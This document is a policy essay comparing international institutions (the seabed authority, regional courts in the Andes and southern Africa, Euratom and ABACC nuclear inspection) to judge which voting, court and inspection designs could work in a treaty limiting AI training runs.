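The 1982 law of the sea convention declared the minerals under the high seas "the common heritage of mankind" and created an authority, based in Jamaica, to license mining. The United States objected to much more than the voting rules. Companies would have had to share technology with the authority's own mining enterprise and accept limits on production, and three-quarters of the parties could eventually have changed the system for everyone.

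A 1994 agreement removed or weakened all of these provisions. It also changed how the authority's 36-member Council votes. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision on substance needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority in any of four chambers opposes it. One chamber consists of four large consumers of the minerals, another of four states chosen from the eight largest investors, and a third of four major exporters. The developing countries elected in the remaining groups form the fourth. Three of the four investors can therefore block a measure that the other 33 Council members support. Forethought says every bloc must vote in favour, which is slightly stricter than the actual rule.

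By contrast, once the technical commission recommends an application to mine, the Council can reject it only with two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber, so two of the four investors can block a rejection. Decisions on sharing the profits require consensus. The agreement also reserves a seat for the United States, as the country with the largest economy in 1994, if it joins.

Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out of the authority because the authority would not accept weighted voting. This probably exaggerates the effect of the voting rule. Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had also rejected the 1982 text, and all three joined by 1997 without weighted votes. The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement, and presidents of both parties later asked the Senate to approve the convention. A Senate committee backed it in 2004 and 2007, but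 the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to deny it the required two-thirds. Their main objections concerned sovereignty and payments to an international body, and a larger American vote would not have resolved the objection about sovereignty.

The United States also lost little by staying out. It treats most of the convention's navigation rules as customary law, which binds even states that haven't joined, and nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially. So the voting rules help explain why the industrial states refused in 1982, but American domestic politics better explains why the United States still hasn't joined.

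### Mining outside the authority

In April 2025 President Trump ordered faster permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 US law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its US subsidiary within days. The US ocean agency, NOAA, later certified the company's exploration application, the first such step since Trump took office, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Center sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents from the public. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that another applicant passed an early check in June. The Metals Company expects a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology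 News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The authority cannot stop the United States from issuing a permit, but its members have some influence over The Metals Company. The company has relied on a Swiss-based firm for its collecting ship and on a Japanese smelter for trial processing, and both Switzerland and Japan belong to the authority. Under the convention, members must not recognise mining claims made outside its rules. The Swiss and Japanese governments could therefore make the project much harder if they were willing to quarrel with Washington.

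### What predicts compliance

These cases fit a simple comparison. Suppose complying with a decision costs a state c, the others detect a breach with probability p, and they then withhold benefits worth s. The state has a reason to comply if

c < p × s.

If the other members can withhold only the benefits of membership, the penalty for defying a decision, s, cannot be larger than the value of those benefits. If complying would hurt a state more than losing them, the decision will fail even with perfect monitoring, because the state can leave. The EU published relocation figures for every country, so the probability of detecting non-compliance, p, was close to 1. But for years the penalty was close to zero, while complying would have done the Hungarian government serious political damage.

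States are reluctant to punish a powerful state because it can retaliate. In 2003 the EU's finance ministers declined to act against France and Germany, whose deficits had exceeded the limit for euro members. But powerful states sometimes give way. The same year, the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs, and the EU prepared duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports, including goods from swing states in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs that December.

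Scholars disagree about how much penalties matter. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that when states break treaties, it is mostly because the terms are unclear or because they lack the means to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks high because most treaties ask for little that states would not do anyway. Their reply is a reason to be careful with Forethought's association of unanimity with high compliance, since states will naturally follow a rule that any of them could have weakened before it was adopted.

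### A cap on a training run

Suppose the United States joins an AI body, and a majority then votes to lower the limit on calculations in a training run just as an American company is about to exceed the new limit. All the conditions favour defiance. The company would lose its next product, and the government might lose a military advantage. The United States would have reason to comply only if the benefits of membership outweighed these very large losses. It is also better able to retaliate than any other member.

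Monitoring would be only moderately reliable. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Outsiders can see the data centres and estimate their power use, but they cannot easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, so they would need inspectors or the company's records. Compliance would depend on the American government acting against its own company, much as the relocation of asylum seekers depended on the Hungarian interior ministry.

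The exit clause deserves as much attention as the cap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a government could give notice when it began a training run and leave before the run ended. A notice period of a year or more, with inspections continuing throughout, would at least give other members time to respond.

### What other states could withhold

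Access to markets is the leverage that other states could use most directly, because they can refuse a model without any help from Washington. Suppose members ban all products of a company that breaks the cap. The company earns a share b of its revenue in their markets, and the forbidden model would raise its revenue everywhere else by a proportion g. Obeying the cap earns it more if

b > g / (1 + g).

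If the model would raise revenue elsewhere by 10%, members with 9% of the company's sales could deter the company. If it would raise revenue by half, they would need more than a third of sales. The threat therefore works better against small breaches than against a model that is far ahead of its rivals. The EU has less power than this example assumes, because the AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model but does not provide for banning the company's other products.

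Companies have already shown that they will give up some European business. In April 2025 Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models excluded firms based in the EU. Governments can also lose their nerve. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and that August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. But threats can work in the other direction. In January 2026 he announced tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, then withdrew them four days later, after EU leaders had discussed retaliation and share prices had fallen. (He credited a deal with NATO's secretary-general.)

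A chip embargo would be more damaging but slower. The Netherlands could in principle cut off chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could cut off chips, but a developer could still finish the disputed run on chips it already had. The Dutch machines contain American parts, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, so neither is likely to try. China has more freedom. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for chipmaking equipment and many other products. The United States threatened an extra 100% tariff, and within three weeks the two sides had agreed to suspend several of their measures for a year. This is the clearest recent case of another state making Washington bargain over technology, but China was defending its own interests and had no common rule to enforce.

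The United States has a stronger position in chips than China. Its export controls since 2022 have made advanced computing scarcer in China, but they did not prevent the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing a model close to the American leaders in January 2025. Such leverage also weakens over time. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips so that they would use domestic ones, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in return for 25% of the revenue. An AI body that relied on chip controls would depend on the American government rejecting such deals.

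Cloud services give other countries almost no leverage over the United States. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, so Europeans would be the first to risk losing service in a dispute. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. A cloud provider could refuse to host a training run above the cap, which would constrain developers who rent computing power, including those in countries that never joined. American providers would do this only if their government wanted them to. If a data centre in Norway or the Emirates enforced the cap against an American company, the company could move the run to the United States.

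## Which regional arrangements work outside their region

Outvoted states in the EU usually comply because they share a court, a large market and a budget. A body that included the United States and China would have none of these, but parts of the EU's design might still work there, as might parts of ASEAN's or the African Union's. A rule transfers if the conditions that made it work in its own region also exist in the new body, or if something else can replace them. People who recommend a regional model can check these conditions one at a time.

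### Five conditions and their substitutes

Regional rules work best when the members are few and similar, so that losing a vote rarely harms any of them much. Members also need a shared market, so that a government that defies the others has something to lose. They need trusted courts, so that a company can use a common rule against its own government. No member should be able to ignore the rest. The results of the task should also be easy to observe, as when a tariff disappears at a border.

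Some of these conditions have substitutes. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have no common market, but the treaty gave other countries a reason to join by banning its parties from trading the listed gases with them. Inspectors can uncover activity that would otherwise stay hidden, and a small council can substitute for a small membership. It is much harder to compensate for a member that can ignore the rest. Germany produces about a quarter of the EU's output but still depends on selling to its neighbours. The United States could lose a vote on advanced AI and carry on with its own chips, companies and customers.

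These conditions come from comparing a few dozen organisations that differ in many ways at once, so they are more useful for identifying designs that will probably fail than for guaranteeing that a design will work.

### What happened when regions copied the EU

Governments in other regions have copied the EU many times, which has tested whether its arrangements work elsewhere. In *Does Regionalism Diffuse?*, Jetschke and Lenz (2013) point out that regional organisations tend to appear in clusters and resemble one another, although scholars mostly explain each one by the politics of its own region or by pressure from powerful states. They suggest studying how designs spread between organisations.

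*Institutional pioneers in world politics*, by Lenz and Burilkov, studies 34 regional organisations from 1950 to 2010. Organisations delegated more authority to independent bodies when they had closer dealings with the EU, which offers money and regular meetings. They also delegated more as the EU itself delegated more, and the EU's example had a larger effect than direct contact. Both effects were strongest where the founding treaty contained open-ended commitments. Lenz's 2021 book, *Interorganizational Diffusion in International Relations*, finds the same for 35 organisations up to 2017. The effect of the EU's example is hard to isolate, though, because the EU's level of delegation is a single number each year, so anything else that changed worldwide over the same decades could produce a similar pattern.

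Copying has not made regional organisations more alike overall, according to *Explaining the Similarity of Regional Organizations*. Its explanation is that designs spread only when governments want something new, have a chance to learn about it and face no obstacle at home, so governments tend to borrow selectively. Jetschke argues that even ASEAN, which few people think of as imitating Europe, took over some European policies and institutions. It did not borrow majority voting, but in Jetschke's account it adopted its Charter partly in the hope that a borrowed design would solve its cooperation problems.

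A region can also borrow an institution without making it work. Lenz and Burilkov call the relationship between an institution's design and actual cooperation ambiguous, and cite researchers on both sides. In *Crafting Cooperation* (2007), Amitav Acharya, Alastair Iain Johnston and other scholars compared regional bodies in Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Middle East. They found that more formal organisations were not reliably more effective, and that what leaders needed at home, above all to stay in power, often mattered more. In the chapter on the Arab League, Michael Barnett and Etel Solingen argue that its founders wanted a weak organisation because they feared that Arab unity, which they praised in public, would threaten their own rule.

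The comparison covers only a handful of regions, and it cannot fully separate the effects of weak design from those of unwilling governments, because unwilling governments choose weak designs. It still gives good reason not to judge an AI treaty by its formal structure.

### The Andean court

Courts are a good test of whether a regional model works elsewhere, because lawsuits leave records. Alter and Helfer, in *Transplanting International Courts*, count eleven courts modelled on the EU's Court of Justice. They consider the court of the Andean Community, whose members are now Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, arguably the most successful. When they were writing, it had issued more than 2,000 rulings since 1987, making it the third most active international court.

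More than 90% of the rulings that national courts requested from the Andean court concern intellectual property, mainly trademarks and patents, according to Helfer, Alter and Guerzovich in *Islands of Effective International Adjudication*. In a typical case, a company challenges a trademark decision in a national court, which asks the Andean court what the common rule means. National patent offices then apply the answer to later cases. Governments had created or rebuilt these offices in the 1990s, so their staff had few established practices to defend, and several offices had their own income from application fees.

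The Andean court has resisted outside pressure over patents. The pharmaceutical industry wanted patents on second uses of known medicines, and many Latin American countries allowed them. The court held that the Andean members' common rules did not allow such patents, and the members' patent offices followed the ruling.

The Andean court has done little outside intellectual property, and Helfer and colleagues suggest three reasons. Andean rules on subjects such as telecommunications and tax are full of loopholes, partly because the members do only about a tenth of their trade with each other and care more about other markets. The judges have also read those rules narrowly. Most importantly, few lawyers or officials have a professional interest in seeing the rules enforced. Alter and Helfer give the example of national restrictions on alcohol that broke Andean law. The court got Ecuador to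 change its policy but not Colombia, whose courts did not help enforce the ruling.

In a dispute about medicines, these governments acted without consensus, and one of them soon left. In 2005 the court ruled against a Colombian decree that gave drug companies up to five years of exclusive rights over their test data. Colombia then asked the other governments to affirm that the decree was consistent with Andean law, but they could not agree. At a meeting in April 2006, Bolivia and Venezuela had no vote because they had not paid their dues, and the other three members adopted a text that allowed the decree. Venezuela left the Community two weeks later. President Hugo Chávez blamed other members' trade agreements with the United States, while a Colombian trade official called the vote the "last straw".

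An AI court might succeed in a similarly narrow field. Developers that wanted one test certificate to count in many countries would have good reason to sue a regulator that refused to recognise it. National testing institutes, like the Andean patent offices, are new and specialised, and might welcome a common answer to technical questions. A complaint that a government had let its armed forces exceed a limit on AI training would not have similar support from developers or testing institutes.

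### The Southern African tribunal

The 16-member Southern African Development Community (SADC) copied the EU's court partly to please its funders. Lenz and Burilkov describe how the EU and other donors considered moving their money elsewhere in the mid-1990s, and how this threat led SADC to strengthen its secretariat and set up a tribunal. A British judge paid by the European Community helped draft the tribunal's rules, according to Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016) in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*. People could sue their own governments at the tribunal once they had tried their national courts.

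In 2007 Michael Campbell, a white farmer in Zimbabwe, asked the SADC tribunal to stop the government from seizing his land. The judges ruled in November 2008 that Zimbabwe had denied Campbell and other farmers access to the courts, discriminated against them by race and failed to pay fair compensation. President Robert Mugabe called the case "absolute nonsense". The tribunal reported Zimbabwe's defiance to SADC's leaders, who took no action against the country.

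Zimbabwe then challenged the tribunal, at first by arguing that too few states had ratified its founding protocol. A SADC-commissioned review rejected this argument. But reappointing judges required every member's consent, and in August 2010 SADC's leaders did not renew the terms of five judges, leaving four, too few to accept new cases. The leaders announced a halt to all cases in May 2011, and in 2014 they adopted a new protocol that allows only states to sue.

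Alter and colleagues compare this with two similar courts that survived. After a West African court ordered Gambia to release a journalist and pay him $100,000, Gambia proposed narrowing the court's powers over human rights. Officials in the regional secretariat alerted lawyers and campaigners, who publicised the plan, and the other governments dropped it. In East Africa, Kenya wanted to abolish a court that had stopped its nominees from taking seats in the regional assembly. Kenya won a two-month limit on bringing cases and a new appeals chamber, but had to hold fresh elections for the seats. The three courts had similar formal powers. Alter and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to how well secretariats, lawyers' groups and regional parliaments could organise to defend the courts.

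It also mattered that a judge of the West African court stays in office until a successor arrives, while the Southern African rules did not cover a failure to reappoint judges. Requiring consensus makes a court hard to abolish, but it also lets a single member block the appointments the court needs to keep running. The United States stopped the WTO's appeals body this way. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by keeping its arbitrators and chief inspector in their posts until members agree on replacements.

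The Southern African tribunal has still not reopened. Justice ministers discussed reviving it in July 2025, but the leaders' summit that August did not (Fabricius, *SADC makes tentative move to revive suspended Tribunal*, 2025). In June 2026 a farmers' organisation again asked for judges to be appointed (Chauke, *Call to revive SADC Tribunal grows*, 2026). Two months later, Beukes complained that citizens still had nowhere to take complaints about abuses by their governments (*SADC Caught in Self-Congratulatory Stagnation*, 2026). Yet SADC's members want penalties for some breaches. At their August 2026 summit in eThekwini, South Africa, four of them, including Zimbabwe, signed an amendment that would let the leaders suspend a state whose dues are four or more years late (SAnews, *SADC strengthens regional cooperation through new legal instruments*, 2026).

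### How regional nuclear inspectors work with the IAEA

Nuclear inspection is the strongest case of regional bodies feeding a global one. Inspectors rely on bookkeeping. An operator records how much uranium or plutonium a plant held at the start of a period, how much came in, how much went out and how much remains. Inspectors measure samples, check seals and cameras, and calculate

unexplained difference = (start + received − sent out) − end.

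Measurement errors keep this number from being exactly zero. If the gap is larger than those errors can explain, someone may have diverted material.

Euratom, the European nuclear community that six states founded in 1957, has inspected civil nuclear plants since before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its inspectors work for the European Commission, which can penalise companies directly. In 1990, for example, the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months over an undeclared shipment of uranium.

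During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's members would be inspecting themselves, while the members did not want the IAEA to duplicate Euratom's inspections. Under an agreement signed in 1973, Euratom keeps accounts of nuclear material and carries out inspections, and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. Since 1992 the two have shared more equipment and tried to avoid sending two inspectors to do one job. But the IAEA still draws its own conclusions, and the rest of the world relies on those rather than Euratom's.

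Argentina and Brazil had much less trust to build on. Both had developed uranium enrichment in secret, and in the 1980s neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After both returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency, ABACC. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, so they have a national reason to look carefully. Under an agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA, in force since 1994, the two agencies can coordinate their work but must each reach their own conclusions.

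Outsiders have gradually given ABACC more weight. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, accepted this kind of regional arrangement as a temporary alternative to the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement for countries that want to buy enrichment technology. The ABACC arrangement had already survived a dispute over commercial secrets in 2004, when Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. The two sides agreed that inspectors would check the surrounding pipes and equipment instead.

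A second inspectorate adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the first. Suppose regional and global inspectors each miss 20% of serious breaches. If they work independently, both will miss the same breach 4% of the time. If the global inspectors read the regional team's instruments, whatever fools one team will usually fool the other, and the chance that both miss a breach rises towards 20%. Sharing equipment saves money, but the IAEA needs some measurements of its own to justify its independent conclusions.

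An AI version could keep accounts of computing power. A data centre with 20,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, performs about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 30 days. If the company's declared work accounts for only 90% of them, about 2 × 10²⁴ are unexplained. That is a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but twice the maximum that the draft treaty on superintelligence would allow for a training run. A regional inspectorate could check the logs, and a global one could install its own meters at a sample of sites.

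The comparison with plutonium no longer holds once training ends, because a company can copy a model's weights and still have the original, whereas removing plutonium from a plant leaves a shortfall there. Computing accounts could therefore help to detect a forbidden training run but not a stolen or hidden copy. They also require a complete list of large data centres, because inspectors cannot check the accounts of a site that nobody has declared.

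The political conditions differ too. The IAEA's full inspections apply to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. France, which has them, lets Euratom inspect its civil material but not its military stocks. A limit on AI would have to cover the leading powers themselves. The EU could still do for AI models sold in Europe what Euratom does for nuclear material, since its AI Office can already inspect companies, but few of the leading developers train their models there. ABACC is a better example for the United States and China, which would inspect each other's data centres while a global body checked both. They would first need something like the Argentine and Brazilian presidents' visits to each other's nuclear sites, and could perhaps begin by letting each other's experts observe a single test.

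### Six devices outside their regions

The table applies the five conditions to an AI body that includes the United States, China and other states.

| Device | Conditions that hold | Conditions that fail | Where it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus (ASEAN) | A council of states with leading developers would be small. Consensus needs no court or common market. | The members are rivals, not similar states. | Founding the body and setting its limits |
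| Opt-in participation ("ASEAN minus X") | Willing states can observe the results of joint training and testing without the others. | A leading power can stay out and ignore the rule. | Training, test methods, access to computing power |
| Qualified majority (EU) | Many members depend on each other's markets. | The United States and China could ignore a decision, and no trusted court could hold them to it. | Budgets and routine changes to tests |
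| Right of proposal for staff (EU, African Union) | Governments can judge a proposal by observable test scores. They keep the final say, so they need no court. | Rivals may not trust staff from the other side. | Drafting new thresholds |
| Binding court (EU, Andean Community) | Companies that sell abroad would use it. | Neither leading power trusts an outside court on security, and either could ignore one. | Disputes over test certificates |
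| Regional inspection (Euratom, ABACC) | Large data centres are few and visible. | Copied weights are easy to hide, and the two leading powers share no inspectorate. | Checking declared data centres |

The staff's right to make proposals looks the easiest arrangement to transfer. Hooghe and Marks found that states can give an organisation strong staff without accepting majority voting, so the United States and China could let officials propose a new threshold and still keep their vetoes. Outside Europe, the African Union and ECOWAS have already copied this power. But governments can leave a proposal unanswered, so an AI treaty should require members to respond by a deadline. Appointing two heads of staff, one acceptable to each leading power, might reduce suspicion, though they could also block each other.

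A binding court with power over national security seems the hardest arrangement to reproduce outside its region. In 1985 the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, after Nicaragua had sued it for supporting armed rebels. China rejected a 2016 arbitration award against its claims in the South China Sea. Neither country faced consequences serious enough to make it reverse its decision.

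Governments can also create the missing conditions among a smaller group. Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have independent courts and trade heavily with one another, and none of them could easily ignore the rest. They could probably adopt common tests by qualified majority. Few of the leading developers are based in these markets, but the tests could still apply to those that sell there.

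Some writers think the search for a design to copy is a mistake. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, analysed 327 documents on AI from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. They argue that different institutions can do the same job. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, the EU relies on legal duties, while ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users. This fits the idea that a missing condition may have a substitute. However, similar stated aims do not show that voluntary standards reduce bias as much as legal duties do. With a safety threshold, the laxest system would also still determine the level of protection for everyone.

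Louisa Tomar argued in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026 that regional bodies should do more of the work themselves, saying that bodies like ASEAN already appear better than global ones at building trust and lowering compliance costs. Tomar mainly wants to create markets for companies in emerging economies. That task suits neighbours because they trade with one another and can soon see whether investment arrives. But this gives little reason to expect that a region without leading AI developers could restrain those based elsewhere.

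### Whether AI is too different for any analogy

Many critics doubt that precedents from other fields can guide AI governance. Hatz collects their objections in a review of research comparing AI with nuclear technology. They argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital, hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably. Private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Most of these points apply equally to comparisons with trade or regional security.

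Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can show that a policy that worked in one field would fail in another, and give people precise terms for explaining why. This is a good reason to study precedents, but a weaker reason to copy them. Comparing uranium with model weights, for instance, is valuable mainly because it shows which part of nuclear inspection would not work for AI.

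The critics are more convincing about inspection than about rules on votes, staff and courts. Inspection depends on the physical properties of what inspectors have to find, so AI's peculiarities threaten it more than any other device, even though it has the best record of linking regional and global bodies. The other rules mainly have to deal with governments, which are no easier to outvote when the subject is new. Zimbabwe blocked the reappointment of judges over farmland, and the United States did so over trade. A government whose leading AI company had just lost a case would have the same motive to block judges.

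The technology still affects how much trust governments need. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that the more complex technologies required closer technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Joint tests of advanced AI models would probably raise the same difficulty.

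In another study in the review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other's weapons. On this view, a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Argentina and Brazil are a partial counterexample, since they opened their nuclear plants to each other before either had a bomb. But both had concluded by then that an arms race with a neighbour was not worth pursuing, and the United States and China have not yet concluded that about AI.
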